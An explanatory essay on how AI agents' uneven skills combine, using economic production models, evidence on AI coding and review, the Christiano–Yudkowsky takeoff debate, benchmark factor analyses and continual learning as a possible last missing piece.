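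Errors may still accumulate within each category. An agent building a 3D model of a house has more chances to contradict itself if the house has 40 rooms than if it has four. The July analysis could easily have missed a moderate decline in success on longer projects, because even the best model had completed only about 38 of the 240 projects, and dividing these by length leaves few in each group. But the analysis does rule out length as the main reason agents failed. Most of the projects they failed must have contained something they did badly at any length, such as judging how a picture looks or operating design software.

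## Why improving one skill adds little when others lag

The Remote Labor Index suggests that doing one thing badly can make an agent fail a project it otherwise does well. The same could happen with the quarterly sales report. An agent might plan the work sensibly and get every sum right, but the sales director can't use a report that treats the two merged regions as separate. How much better reasoning helps an agent therefore depends on its other skills, and economists have several ways to model this.

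### Three ways to combine skills

In 1986 a rubber seal called an O-ring failed in cold weather and destroyed the space shuttle *Challenger*, although most of the shuttle was working. The economist Michael Kremer named a 1993 theory of production after it. In the O-ring model, production depends on several essential tasks, and one weak task reduces the value of the whole, as Gans explains in *The Last Ten Per Cent*. Many ordinary jobs seem to fit. A cook can't follow most of a recipe, and a drummer can't be mostly on the beat, as aleximas points out in *How Will AI-driven Automation Actually Affect Jobs?*

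In the simplest version of the model, output *Y* is the product of the qualities *q* of *n* tasks:

*Y* = *q*₁ × *q*₂ × … × *q*ₙ

A stricter rule sets output equal to the quality of the worst task, so improving any other task achieves nothing. A more forgiving rule adds the qualities up or averages them, so that strength in one task makes up for weakness in another. The constant-elasticity-of-substitution (CES) formula joins all three:

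*Y* = ((*q*₁^ρ + *q*₂^ρ + … + *q*ₙ^ρ) / *n*)^(1/ρ)

When ρ is 1, the formula gives the average. As ρ approaches zero, it gives the *n*th root of Kremer's product, which ranks agents in the same order as the product. As ρ approaches minus infinity, it gives the minimum. Economists usually describe these cases by the elasticity of substitution, σ = 1 / (1 − ρ), which is infinite for the average, 1 for the product and 0 for the minimum. The lower the elasticity, the less strength in one skill can make up for weakness in another.

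### A worked example

Suppose a job requires five skills, and an agent has a score between 0 and 1 for each. It scores 0.6 for reasoning, which here includes carrying out the steps without slips. It also scores 0.6 for checking its work, and 0.7 each for having the necessary knowledge, keeping track of the job and understanding unstated requirements. A new model raises the reasoning score to 0.95 and leaves the other four unchanged. These numbers are illustrative, since nobody has measured the five skills on a common scale.

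| Rule | Reasoning at 0.60 | Reasoning at 0.95 | Perfect reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average | 66% | 73% | 74% |
| Product | 12% | 20% | 21% |
| Minimum | 60% | 60% | 60% |

The three rules use different scales, so only changes within a row are meaningful. Under the minimum rule, improving reasoning changes nothing, because checking was just as weak to begin with and still limits the agent.

If each score is the chance that the agent gets that part of the job right, the product of the scores is its chance of completing the whole job. Improving the reasoning score by 58% raises that chance by 58% too, but only to 20%, and perfect reasoning would raise it only to 21%. Adding 0.1 to each of the other four scores would raise it from 20% to 34%.

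Skills whose scores multiply are complementary, meaning that improving one helps more when the others are stronger. If the other four scores were all 0.9, the same improvement in reasoning would raise the success rate from 39% to 62%, a gain of 23 percentage points instead of seven.

The product gives the right success rate only if the five parts succeed or fail independently, but a job that is obscure in one way may be obscure in others. In the extreme case, whenever one of the agent's stronger skills fails on a job, all the weaker ones fail too. The agent then completes 60% of its jobs, as under the minimum rule, and better reasoning still doesn't help. The example also holds the other scores fixed, although better reasoning can raise them a little, for instance by helping an agent recall a fact or notice that it should ask a question. If the new model also raised checking from 0.6 to 0.7,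 the success rate would be 23% instead of 20%.

### Why firms may adopt several tools at once

*O-Ring Automation* (Gans and Goldfarb, 2026) applies Kremer's idea to a worker who divides a fixed amount of time among essential tasks. When a machine takes over one task, the worker has more time for the rest and does them better, which Gans and Goldfarb call the focus mechanism. Gans gives the example of a lawyer who no longer has to review documents and can take more care over strategy.

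The value of automating one task depends on which other tasks a firm has automated, so firms may have to adopt machines for several tasks at once, even when the machines improve smoothly.

In a simplified example with invented numbers, a worker has three essential tasks, and the quality of each equals the share of the day the worker spends on it. The day's output is worth $1,000 times the product of the three qualities. Machines of quality *m* can do two of the tasks, and each machine costs $150 a day.

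| Machines | Value of a day's output | Value minus machine cost, *m* = 0.5 | Value minus machine cost, *m* = 0.6 |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | $1,000 × (1/3)³ = $37 | $37 | $37 |
| One | $1,000 × *m* × (1/2)² | −$25 | $0 |
| Two | $1,000 × *m*² | −$50 | $60 |

The firm does best without machines until their quality reaches about 0.58, when it does best to switch straight to two. One machine is never the best choice, because it isn't worth its price while the worker still has to rush the other two tasks. At the switch, daily output rises from $37 to about $337, although the machines have hardly improved.

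An employer that looked only at its own output could mistake this for a sudden advance in the technology. Before the switch, it might conclude that steady improvements in the machines had no effect.

Gans and Goldfarb also criticise forecasts that count how many of an occupation's tasks AI could do. If the tasks are complements, such forecasts overstate how many workers AI will displace. Partial automation can even raise workers' income, because it makes their remaining tasks more valuable.

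### Chains of steps without a human check

The order of the steps also matters, according to Demirer, Horton and colleagues (2026), in *Chaining Tasks, Redefining Work*. In their model, a person prompts an AI system to do a step, checks the result, and has the system try again if it is wrong. If the system does several steps in a row, the person checks only the last result. Demirer, Horton and colleagues call such a run an AI chain. Let *t* be the time it takes to prompt and check once, and let *q*₁ to *q*ₖ be the chances that the system gets each of *k* steps right. The chain then costs the person an expected time of

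*t* / (*q*₁ × *q*₂ × … × *q*ₖ)

A longer chain saves checks but fails more often, for the same reason that small error rates multiply over many steps.

One of their examples has two steps that suit AI fairly well and two that don't. A person takes 8 units of time to do a suitable step by hand. Prompting and checking take 6 units per attempt, and the AI system succeeds 70% of the time, so using it for one step takes 6 / 0.7, or 8.6 units on average, which is slower than working by hand. But if the two suitable steps are next to each other, a single check covers both, and together they take 6 / 0.7², or 12.2 units, compared with 16 by hand. If an unsuitable step separates them, the person does all four steps by hand.

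The order of the work determines whether anyone uses the system, even when its ability is the same. In the sales report, extracting the orders and converting the euros might form a chain, but not if someone has to phone the German office between the two steps.

The model also predicts that steady progress brings uneven returns. In a two-step example, the firm assigns the AI system one step once a measure of AI quality passes 0.5, and both steps only once it passes about 0.92. Between those points, each improvement brings a smaller saving than the last. At about 0.92, the saving from each improvement jumps, because each one now makes both steps more reliable.

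Demirer, Horton and colleagues looked for chains in real work using O\*NET, a US government database of the tasks in each occupation, and Anthropic's Economic Index, which records which tasks AI already performs. O\*NET doesn't list tasks in the order people do them, so the researchers had a language model arrange them. Runs of AI-performed tasks averaged 1.45 tasks, longer than when the researchers shuffled the order. They repeated the test on business processes whose order practitioners had documented. The average there was only 1.16, but still longer than chance would produce.

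AI was also more likely to perform a task if it performed an adjacent one. After controlling for the type of occupation or activity, the difference was four to six percentage points, which is substantial because AI performed only about 13% of the O\*NET tasks.

The evidence is mixed on whether firms use AI less when the steps it suits are scattered. The pattern was clear in the business processes but not in the occupations. All these results are correlations, and neighbouring tasks may use the same documents and software, so that AI suits both or neither. The usage data come from a 2025 study, so newer agents may handle longer runs of tasks, though an average run of fewer than two tasks is still very short compared with a whole job.

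### More code but few more releases

Software development gives a clear view of what happens after AI speeds up one stage of a job. Programmers on GitHub, a site for storing and sharing code, record each set of changes as a commit, send finished work to colleagues for review as a pull request, and publish a version of the program as a release. In *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code*, Demirer, Musolff and Yang (2026) followed more than 100,000 programmers through these stages. They compared each programmer who adopted an AI tool with a similarly active one from a year earlier, when fewer people used such tools.

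The table gives the combined effect of three kinds of tool: autocomplete, agents that work alongside a programmer, and agents that work unattended.

| Measure | Output, as a multiple of output without the tools |
|---|---|
| Lines of code | 17.3 |
| Files changed | 3.9 |
| Commits | 2.8 |
| Pull requests | 2.5 |
| Projects worked on | 1.5 |
| Releases | 1.3 |

Demirer, Musolff and Yang attribute the decline to the human effort that each later stage still needs, such as reviewing and coordinating changes. They estimate an elasticity of substitution of 0.25 between the work arriving from one stage and human effort at the next. This puts software development between Kremer's product, where the elasticity is 1, and a strict weakest link, where it is 0.

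In their model, suppose that AI multiplies the output of one stage by *A* while human effort at the next stage stays the same. The next stage's output is then multiplied by

(θ*A*^ρ + 1 − θ)^(1/ρ)

where θ is the percentage by which output rises when the incoming work grows by 1%. An elasticity of 0.25 corresponds to a ρ of −3. If θ is 0.5, doubling the incoming code raises the next stage's output by 21%, and multiplying it by ten raises it by 26%. Even unlimited code would raise it by only 26%. If the elasticity were 1, as for a product, doubling the code would add 41% and there would be no ceiling.

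Demirer, Musolff and Yang inferred the human bottleneck from this pattern without measuring how long people spent on review. Part of the decline could have other explanations. AI may write more lines of code to do the same thing, and programmers may make more changes to existing projects without needing to start new ones. GitHub activity data are also a poor measure of quality, so a release in 2026 might contain more improvements than one in 2022.

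Since mid-2025, the number of new apps has risen in three of the four marketplaces that Demirer, Musolff and Yang examined, including Apple's and Google's. But total use of new apps in the first three months after release has not increased. The additional apps may be poor, or people may need longer to discover them.

### Code review at one company

*AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) draws on records of the review stage at a software company with several hundred engineers. In June 2025, the company's chief technology officer announced that AI should double the number of pull requests each engineer completed. The company did not limit spending on AI tools. By April 2026, active programmers were submitting an average of 44.3 pull requests a month, up from 21.2 in early 2025.

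The company's pull requests grew to 3.1 times their earlier number, but the number of people reviewing them grew to only 1.5 times, so each reviewer had about twice as many to handle. The share of pull requests reviewed by a person fell from 89% to 68%, and the share with a written comment from a person fell from about 39% to 21%. Automated review rose from about 19% to 84%.

Under a strict weakest-link rule, output could have grown only as fast as human review. Output grew faster because the company required less review. The share of changes that programmers later reversed did not rise, so some of the earlier review may have been unnecessary. But the reversal rate doesn't count faults that nobody has found yet or code that will be hard to maintain. He, Agarwal and colleagues conclude only that quality did not drop suddenly. They also caution that the company was an unusually favourable case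 and that pull requests don't measure the value of the work.

Automated review would remove the bottleneck if it were good enough, but the developer survey and interviews in *Level Up! AI-Driven Challenges and Adaptations to Code Review Practices* (2026) don't support the idea that AI review eliminates the difficulties caused by extra volume. The interviews suggest that growing volume leads developers to try AI review. Between 39% and 46% of respondents used AI to draft review comments that they then checked, while 13–23% let it generate comments autonomously. A model that reviews its own code may also miss its mistakes, since models gain least from checking their own work.

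### How much a little human help can add

People also contribute while an agent is working. In September 2026, OpenAI announced that it had an "automated research intern", a system that carries out well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. The definition doesn't specify how much direction the system needs, so the person directing it may contribute a little or a lot to a successful task.

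The worked example shows why a little help can matter so much. Suppose a person answers questions from the agent with better reasoning and checks its results. If this raises both checking and understanding of requirements to 0.95, the success rate rises from 20% to 42%. A company can therefore get a lot of useful work from an agent that it couldn't leave alone. But a success is weaker evidence of the agent's own ability if the person corrected errors or supplied missing facts than if they only approved an action.

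Some firms may keep people involved because replacing them costs too much. Li, Aboutorabi and colleagues (2026), in *Economics of Human and AI Collaboration*, argue that each further gain in accuracy costs more than the one before, so the cheapest arrangement often leaves the hardest cases to people. They estimated these costs for computer vision, not language models. A firm acting alone could profitably automate tasks that account for about 11% of the pay for work suited to computer vision. The share rises sharply when one provider develops a system for many firms, which share the cost.

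### Whether slow organisations held back the gains

A rival explanation is that the models were already capable enough, but companies had not learned to use them. Similarly, firms' heavy investment in computers from the 1970s to the 1990s raised productivity only when they also reorganised their work and developed new skills. On this view, agents would bring larger gains once companies wrote down what staff know, gave agents access to their systems and changed who approves what.

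Results at the company with the doubling target offer some support for this. Announcing the target had little effect, but a programmer's output rose by about 12% when they started using AI and doubled after about nine months of use. If only the models' ability mattered, new users should have got most of the benefit at once.

However, Anthropic released three stronger models during the same period, and He and colleagues could not separate their effect from that of experience. An imaginary release in August 2025, a month with no new model, appeared to have as large an effect as the real ones. Productive programmers also accumulate more AI use, so heavy use may partly result from high output.

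In a 2026 experiment cited by Demirer, Horton and colleagues, Kim and colleagues gave startups the same AI tools and training, and varied only what the founders learned about reorganising production. The results support the view that technology brings benefits mainly when organisations change along with it.

Slow adoption by companies can't explain the failures on the Remote Labor Index. The agents received complete briefs and files and needed no manager's approval or new company procedure, yet the best one failed nearly all the projects in 2025. They could not finish the projects alone because of weak skills. Slow adoption may still explain why companies gained less than they could have from agents working with people.

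Results from one company also suggest that management doesn't fully explain how much AI helps. Adopting AI raised programmers' output by 44% in code repositories created since 2022 and by about 12% in older ones, though the smaller estimate is too uncertain to distinguish from no effect. Both kinds of repository had the same productivity target and budget policy. Older code may depend more on unwritten knowledge, which agents lack. But the newer repositories also used more modern technology, so the comparison doesn't show whether unwritten knowledge explains the difference.

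A company could separate the two explanations by giving randomly chosen teams a new model while the others kept the old one, without changing anyone's procedures. If output rose soon after the switch, the old model's ability had been a limit. If teams with the old model also kept improving for months, experience or better organisation was contributing. He and colleagues similarly call for staggered introductions and comparisons across companies.

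Records of why people intervene would also help. Frequent corrections of wrong figures or missing requirements would indicate weak skills, while routine approvals of sound work would indicate slow procedures. A company could also randomly assign AI-written changes to human or automated review, then count the faults users found over the next year. If the two groups had equally few faults, human review would have been delaying work that was already good enough.

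## Gradual progress or one last missing piece

In the example of an agent with five skills, perfect reasoning raised the success rate only to 21%, because the other four skills were still weak. Small gains like this don't rule out a large one later. If developers repaired the other four skills one at a time, the last repair might help far more than any earlier one.

Writers on AI argued about this years before o1. They were discussing artificial general intelligence (AGI), a system that can do roughly the intellectual work that people can, and they called the transition to such systems and beyond a takeoff. Two of the main participants were Paul Christiano, an AI alignment researcher, and Eliezer Yudkowsky, a co-founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute. In a 2021 online discussion with Christiano, Yudkowsky objected passage by passage to an essay Christiano had published in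 2018.

### The case for gradual progress

In *Takeoff speeds*, Christiano (2018) argued that it is easier to build a slightly worse version of something than the thing itself, so someone will probably build a slightly worse AI before anyone builds an incredibly intelligent one. He argued that this earlier system would already change the world almost as much.

Even a "slow" takeoff would be fast by ordinary standards. Christiano defined it as one in which world output doubles over some four-year period before it first doubles within one year. Doubling in four years means growth of about 19% a year, compared with the roughly 3% he took as normal.

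Christiano expected the usefulness of AI to rise fairly smoothly because developers select for it. A company that sells agents has a reason to find whatever most limits them and to sell each partial fix. Human evolution looks like a counterexample, because chimpanzees have brains much like ours and almost no technology. Christiano replied that evolution never selected chimpanzees for being useful. A process can improve steadily on whatever it selects for while other traits change suddenly.

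In 2018 the research group AI Impacts used the history of technology to assess whether AGI was likely to involve a sudden jump in progress. Its *Likelihood of discontinuous progress around the development of AGI* measures a jump by how many years the same improvement would have taken at the earlier rate. For example, chess programs made a jump in 2007 worth slightly more than five years. Jumps of more than about ten years were rare, and the group had verified only around five of them. It then reviewed reasons why AGI might be an exception and found none convincing, though it called the question open.

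One of these reasons, "uneven skills", closely resembles the problem of the last weak skill. To replace a person at a task, a machine must be good enough at every skill the task requires. By the time its weakest skill is good enough, it may be far better than a person at the others. A self-driving car that is safe enough for every road might be much better than any human driver at noticing bicycles, so bicycle safety would improve suddenly when such cars became common.

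AI Impacts answered that machines rarely have to replace a person all at once. Drivers already use computers to navigate, so self-driving cars won't suddenly improve navigation. But the group admitted that people can't use all of a machine's strengths this way. If a computer reacts quickly but steers badly, a human driver can't use its quick reactions.

Another reason to expect a sudden jump, called "payoff thresholds", is that steady technical progress can have sudden effects. Boats may improve a little every year until one can reach the next island. AI Impacts replied with an imaginary gun that becomes a hundred times more valuable once its bullets exceed 500 metres a second. Manufacturers would spend up to nearly a hundred times the old cost to reach that speed, so the speed might jump without a jump in value for money. Nuclear weapons seem to fit this pattern, since they brought a leap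 in explosive power per kilogram but not obviously in power per dollar.

The reply works only if manufacturers know where the threshold is, because nobody would spend a hundred times more to cross a threshold they hadn't noticed. *Missing gear for intelligence*, a wiki page on these arguments, asks whether AI Impacts assumes that the threshold can be determined in advance, and the gun example does seem to assume it.

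### The case for a sudden jump

Yudkowsky largely accepted that a slightly worse system would come first, but he denied that it would have nearly the same effect. He argued that a precursor with 19 of the 20 critical insights need not have 95% of the later system's ability, let alone 95% of its impact. He estimated that chimpanzees have at least 95% of the human brain's design, yet they have far less than 10% of our effect on the environment. He also challenged the reader to name an earlier company that had 95% of Jeff Bezos's ideas and is now worth a tenth of Amazon.

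His example from AI was AlphaGo, the program that beat the world's best Go players. He said it added only a little to existing techniques but still broke the trend in playing strength.

Yudkowsky also used bottlenecks to argue for a jump. An AI that designs a vaccine in an hour instead of a day achieves little, because design no longer causes the delay. He expected regulation and other obstacles to hide the effects of improving AI until a system could get around them. The economy could keep growing at its usual rate almost until that point. He thought the jump could be even faster if AI systems improved their own designs.

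Yudkowsky answered that it doesn't matter what evolution was optimizing for, because a fairly small set of genetic changes still produced a very wide range of abilities. In his view, AI developers could also come across a small change with similarly broad effects. He allowed that systems like GPT-3 might improve somewhat more smoothly, because their training covers many subjects shallowly.

The missing ingredient could be small. The wiki page distinguishes a "secret sauce", a major conceptual breakthrough, from a "missing gear", a small part with a large effect. It quotes Yudkowsky's remark that removing a few simple gears that make up 2% of a machine's mass can reduce its performance by far more than 2%.

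### What happens when one weak skill is left

The rule that multiplies skill scores together supports both sides. Suppose an agent scores 0.6 on each of five skills, every job requires all five, and developers raise the scores to 0.99 one at a time.

| Skills repaired | Success rate | Gain from the latest repair |
|---|---|---|
| None | 8% | |
| One | 13% | 5 percentage points |
| Two | 21% | 8 |
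| Three | 35% | 14 |
| Four | 58% | 23 |
| Five | 95% | 37 |

Every repair improves a skill by the same amount and multiplies the success rate by 1.65. But the first repair adds only about five percentage points, while the last adds 37, so someone who saw only the first would underestimate what later repairs could add. The final gain is even larger if the remaining skill is very weak. With four skills at 0.99 and one at 0.2, the success rate is 19%, and improving the last skill to 0.99 raises it to 95%.

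The gain is abrupt only if the last skill itself improves abruptly. When the other four skills stay the same, the success rate is proportional to the score on the fifth. If successive models score 0.2, 0.4, 0.6, 0.8 and 0.99 on it, they complete 19%, 38%, 58%, 77% and 95% of the jobs. Christiano's argument that worse versions come first therefore applies to the last skill as well as to the whole system.

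Real jobs also need different mixes of skills. Suppose that 40% of jobs don't need the weak skill at all. The agent already completes 96% of those, so before the repair it succeeds at 50% of all jobs instead of 19%. The final repair still matters a lot, but the agent had been able to complete half of the jobs for some time.

On the other jobs, a colleague can supply the missing skill. If the colleague does so at a level of 0.9, the two together complete 86% of those jobs. The repair then adds only nine percentage points, though it also saves the colleague's time.

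That saving could itself be a jump. If an agent works on a job for ten minutes and then waits an hour for a colleague's answer, the job takes 70 minutes. Once the agent no longer needs the answer, the job takes ten minutes, which is seven times faster. This is the exception AI Impacts allowed for, because the agent's speed is of little use while it waits. Adoption could also be sudden, since firms that need machines for several tasks at once may wait until the machines are good enough at all of them.

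### Reasoning models as a test

Autonomous work did not take off soon after September 2024, which is evidence against the view that reasoning was the last missing piece. A year later, the best agent completed 2.5% of the projects in the Remote Labor Index. Christiano's view fits the episode better, because prompted chains of thought came first as a weaker form of reasoning, and reasoning models were useful to programmers well before agents could do many jobs alone.

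But the result is only weak evidence against a different missing piece. Yudkowsky argued that one last ingredient could have a very large effect, without claiming that it would be longer reasoning.

Some invented probabilities show how weak the evidence is. Suppose you start out thinking that gradual progress and a missing piece are equally likely, and that if there is a missing piece, there is a 20% chance that it is reasoning. If it is reasoning, the chance of seeing as little improvement in autonomous work as people saw by 2025 is 10%. Otherwise, the chance is 90%. The overall chance of seeing so little improvement is then 74% if there is a missing piece (0.2 × 10% + 0.8 × 90%) and 90% if progress is gradual. Seeing it should raise your probability of gradual progress only from 50% to about 55%.

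In competition mathematics, by contrast, o1 solved about six times as many AIME problems as GPT-4o. An exam problem comes with complete instructions, needs little outside knowledge and fits easily in the context window, so reasoning was probably the main skill that GPT-4o lacked. Improving it had a large effect, as the multiplication rule predicts when the other skills are strong. Even so, OpenAI reported that o1's accuracy rose steadily with training and thinking time. The public saw a jump because OpenAI released only a few versions along the way.

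Whether a rise counts as a jump also depends on the scale. *General capability—and capabilities generally—have no good y-axis* points out that a small gain in a benchmark score can be a large gain in capability, or the reverse. The best score on the Remote Labor Index rose by 13 percentage points between October 2025 and July 2026, and Claude Fable 5.2 later beat Fable 5.1 by 23 points. The later rise is larger in percentage points, but it multiplied the odds of success by three, compared with seven for the earlier rise.

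### Whether the skills are separate

This arithmetic assumes that an agent has distinct skills that can improve separately. In *A Definition of AGI*, Hendrycks, Song and colleagues (2025) likewise divided intelligence into ten broad abilities, using a theory of human intelligence based on a century of test results. Each ability is worth 10 points, and a total of 100 means that an AI matches a well-educated adult.

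| Ability | GPT-4 (2023) | GPT-5 (2025) |
|---|---|---|
| General knowledge | 8 | 9 |
| Reading and writing | 6 | 10 |
| Mathematics | 4 | 10 |
| Reasoning about new problems | 0 | 7 |
| Working memory | 2 | 4 |
| Storing long-term memories | 0 | 0 |
| Retrieving long-term memories | 4 | 4 |
| Vision | 0 | 4 |
| Hearing | 0 | 6 |
| Speed | 3 | 3 |
| **Total** | **27** | **57** |

Reasoning models arrived between the releases of these two systems. Scores for reasoning and mathematics rose greatly, while the score for storing new memories stayed at zero. Hendrycks and colleagues compare intelligence to an engine limited by its weakest parts. They also warn that the framework measures cognitive abilities and doesn't directly predict automation.

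Adding up the points hides such weaknesses. Reynolds (2025), in *From Checklists to Clusters*, objects that a system that cannot retain new information loses only a tenth of the total. Hendrycks and colleagues acknowledge this risk and recommend publishing the whole profile with the total score.

*A Coherence-Based Measure of AGI* (2025) instead recalculates the results with averages in which strengths compensate much less for weaknesses. GPT-5's four working-memory scores are 100% for text, 50% for combining different kinds of input, 25% for vision and 0% for hearing. Their ordinary average is 44%. Their geometric mean, the fourth root of their product, is 1.9% rather than 0%, presumably because a tiny number replaces the zero.

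The exact geometric mean of the ten abilities in the table is zero for both GPT-4 and GPT-5. If GPT-5 scored just one point out of ten for storing memories, its geometric mean would rise to 49%. Raising that score to five would add only eight more percentage points. So this rule predicts a huge jump from even a very poor memory, which is hard to believe because agents with no such memory already do a lot of useful work.

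AI systems can partly compensate for missing abilities by using other strengths, which Hendrycks and colleagues call "capability contortions". A long context window can stand in for long-term memory, and a search engine can make up for unreliable recall. Hendrycks and colleagues criticise these workarounds as inefficient and misleading, and doubt that long contexts will be enough for jobs that take weeks. But workarounds also make a sudden jump in what AI systems can do less likely, because the better the workaround, the less the missing ability will add when systems gain it.

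Other researchers look for skills in the pattern of benchmark scores. Epoch AI's *Benchmark Scores = General Capability + Claudiness* uses principal component analysis, which finds the weighted sums of scores that account for most of the differences between models. The first sum captured about half of the variation across dozens of benchmarks, and every benchmark had a positive weight in it. A model that was good at science questions was usually good at programming too. Epoch AI's *Benchmark correlations* reports a typical correlation of 0.79 between benchmarks of the same kind and 0.68 between benchmarks of different kinds, where 1 would mean identical rankings of models.

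Benchmark scores can be correlated even if no single general ability lies behind them. Newer models are better at nearly everything, so scores on any two benchmarks that include models from 2019 to 2025 will mostly rise together. Epoch AI contrasts a "deep" world, where one underlying ability improves everything, with a "contingent" world, where developers have to work on each ability separately and do so because customers want them all. No skill could lag far behind for long in the deep world, but benchmark scores would look much the same in both.

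Epoch AI found slight evidence for the contingent world in a second pattern, which was much smaller and only borderline significant. Some models were good at working as agents but relatively weak at vision and advanced mathematics. The five most extreme examples were all Claude models, which suggests that Anthropic's focus on coding agents did not automatically make its models excellent at mathematics.

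Reasoning models may have weakened the general pattern. *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI* (Krakauer, 2026) applied the same analysis to four benchmarks in separate periods. One component explained 92% of the variation among models released between March 2023 and March 2024, but only 64% after reasoning models arrived. Krakauer suggests that models had begun to specialise in either deep search or broad recall. But the later figure comes from just four models, and the older tests had become so easy that leading models' scores differed little.

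Studies of this kind also can't detect a skill that every model lacks. If all models score zero for storing memories, that ability explains none of the differences between them, however much work its absence prevents. A dominant general factor is therefore compatible with the uneven profile that Hendrycks and colleagues describe.

*A Four-Axis Bayesian Epoch Capabilities Index* (2026), from the General-Purpose AI Policy Lab, adds human test-takers to try to capture abilities that models lack. Ordinary people do very well on abstract visual puzzles and badly on expert science questions, while many models do the opposite, so no single scale can represent both. Four scales predicted scores that the researchers had held back much better than one did. They cover abstract puzzles, scientific knowledge, older question-answering tests and work as an agent. The agent scale includes the Remote Labor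 Index and a hard programming benchmark.

The researchers also tried a version of their model in which a task requires all its skills at once, as in the multiplication rule. The calculation did not settle on an answer, and a compromise between multiplying and adding predicted scores less well than adding alone. This doesn't refute the multiplication rule, because only 6% of the possible pairs of test-taker and benchmark had a score, and even the simpler model needed extra assumptions, such as that experts are at least as good as ordinary people at everything.

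### Training that improves several skills together

Distinct skills can improve together if training rewards completing whole jobs. In reinforcement learning on long tasks with tools, an agent may have to find files, keep notes, check its work and recover from errors before it receives any reward. Training can then strengthen any habit that makes success more likely.

Under the multiplication rule, this kind of training favours the weakest skill. A small increase in skill *i* raises the success rate *Y* in proportion to *Y*/*q*ᵢ, which is largest for the skill with the lowest *q*ᵢ. The agent in the earlier example has 0.95 for reasoning, 0.6 for checking and 0.7 for each of the other three skills. Adding 0.01 to checking raises its success rate by 0.33 percentage points, while adding the same amount to reasoning raises it by 0.21. But if one skill is at zero, the agent never succeeds and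 never earns a reward, so this training can't supply an ability that is entirely missing.

Modest improvements in every skill would produce a steep rise in completed jobs, even without one last missing piece. An agent with five skills at 0.7 completes 17% of its jobs, compared with 33% at 0.8 and 59% at 0.9. This could partly explain why scores on freelance work rose so quickly in 2026, and it would fit the finding that training a model to ask for help also improved its work in fields outside the training.

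Developers don't publish enough about their training to confirm this. They may instead have paid for each improvement separately. Patel cites Beren Millidge, who attributes progress on benchmarks to billions of dollars of spending as well as to scale and clever research. Epoch AI reaches a similar conclusion about the contingent world, where models could keep improving at almost everything, but only as long as developers could afford the data and computing power for each new skill. Progress would look broad and steady from outside, even though no single breakthrough would produce all the improvements.

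One test would be to train a model on long jobs in one field, such as programming, and then measure how well it checks its work, takes notes and asks questions in an unrelated field. If all three improved, joint training would be a better explanation than separate training for each skill. Epoch AI suggests a similar test, using an unusual benchmark that models haven't seen, but notes that outsiders can't tell what is unusual for a model without knowing its training data.

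### Continual learning as the next candidate

Now that AI systems reason much better, many people think the main thing they still lack is continual learning, or lasting improvement from experience on the job. Patel (2025) calls this lack a huge bottleneck in *Why I don’t think AGI is right around the corner*. He had spent more than a hundred hours using language models to build small tools for his podcast, which helped convince him that large companies make little use of the models because it is hard to get ordinary human-like work out of them, not because managers are slow to change.

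Continual learning is a more plausible last missing piece than reasoning was, because it could fix several other weaknesses. An agent that learned on the job could find out which regions had merged, what the sales director expects and where its own figures tend to go wrong. In the earlier example, the agent with the improved reasoning score completes 20% of its jobs. If learning raised its scores for knowledge, keeping track and understanding requirements from 0.7 to 0.9 each, it would complete 42%. If learning also raised its checking score from 0.6 to 0.9, it would complete 62%.

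Copies of a model could also share what they learned. TBPN Digest's *why continual learning—not raw intelligence—is the real bottleneck to AGI* (2025), a summary of an interview with Patel, describes a model that works as an accountant, a programmer and a researcher at the same time and collects the lessons from all three jobs. The summary equates this with superintelligence. But some lessons would be of little use elsewhere. Knowing that one manufacturer merged two sales regions doesn't help an accountant at another, and companies may not allow an agent to pass on what it learns about them.

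*Are We in a Continual Learning Overhang?* explains why the effect might be sudden. An overhang is ability that has built up but can't yet be used. Models store an enormous amount of knowledge in their weights and can hold hundreds of pages in their context windows, but nothing moves lessons from the window into the weights. If somebody found a good way to do this, the first system to have it would begin with more knowledge than any person. This is a version of the "uneven skills" argument in which memory is the last ability to reach the minimum.

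Patel thinks continual learning will improve gradually, so he doubts that the first company to make progress will get far ahead of its competitors. He would expect a decisive advantage only if a complete solution appeared suddenly.

*When Memories Get Good* describes a path with no breakthrough at all, in which better notes and longer context windows gradually make agents good enough at learning. The remaining faults are ordinary. For example, the model Kimi K2.5 keeps bringing up a note about apples in conversations where it is irrelevant, while Claude ignores the note.

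Others doubt that notes and imitation are enough. *You can't imitation learn how to continual learn* argues that a model can't acquire the ability to keep learning by copying people, and that the learning would have to come from a separate mechanism, such as a program that keeps updating the model's weights. If so, continual learning would be more like a distinct missing piece. But a new mechanism can work badly at first, so the argument doesn't settle how quickly it would become more useful.

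Researchers at the leading companies disagree about how hard the problem is. Transformer's *Teaching AI to learn* reports that Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder of OpenAI, agreed with Patel that it is a major bottleneck. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said in August 2025 that there was some evidence it is "not as difficult as it seems". His colleague Sholto Douglas predicted a satisfying solution in 2026. The notes OpenAI introduced with GPT-6 Astra are more modest than the solution Douglas predicted.

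Continual learning may not be the last missing piece either. *Unsolved research problems on the road to AGI* lists it as one of six problems, along with planning at several levels of detail, learning from video, learning from less data, generalisation and reliability. In a November 2025 interview with Patel, Sutskever singled out generalisation, saying that models "generalize dramatically worse than people". An agent that remembered every correction but couldn't apply one to a slightly different case would still need a lot of supervision. Continual learning would then remove one obstacle but leave others in place, as better reasoning did.

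Even if memory is the last missing piece, its effect depends on how useful a half-working version would be. Suppose an agent remembers half of the sales director's corrections from one quarter to the next. If it shows her which ones it has kept, she has to repeat only the rest, and every improvement in its memory saves her more time, as Christiano would expect. If she can't tell which ones it has forgotten, she has to check them all every quarter. She would then save little time until the agent remembered almost everything, so the benefit would come suddenly even though its memory had improved steadily.
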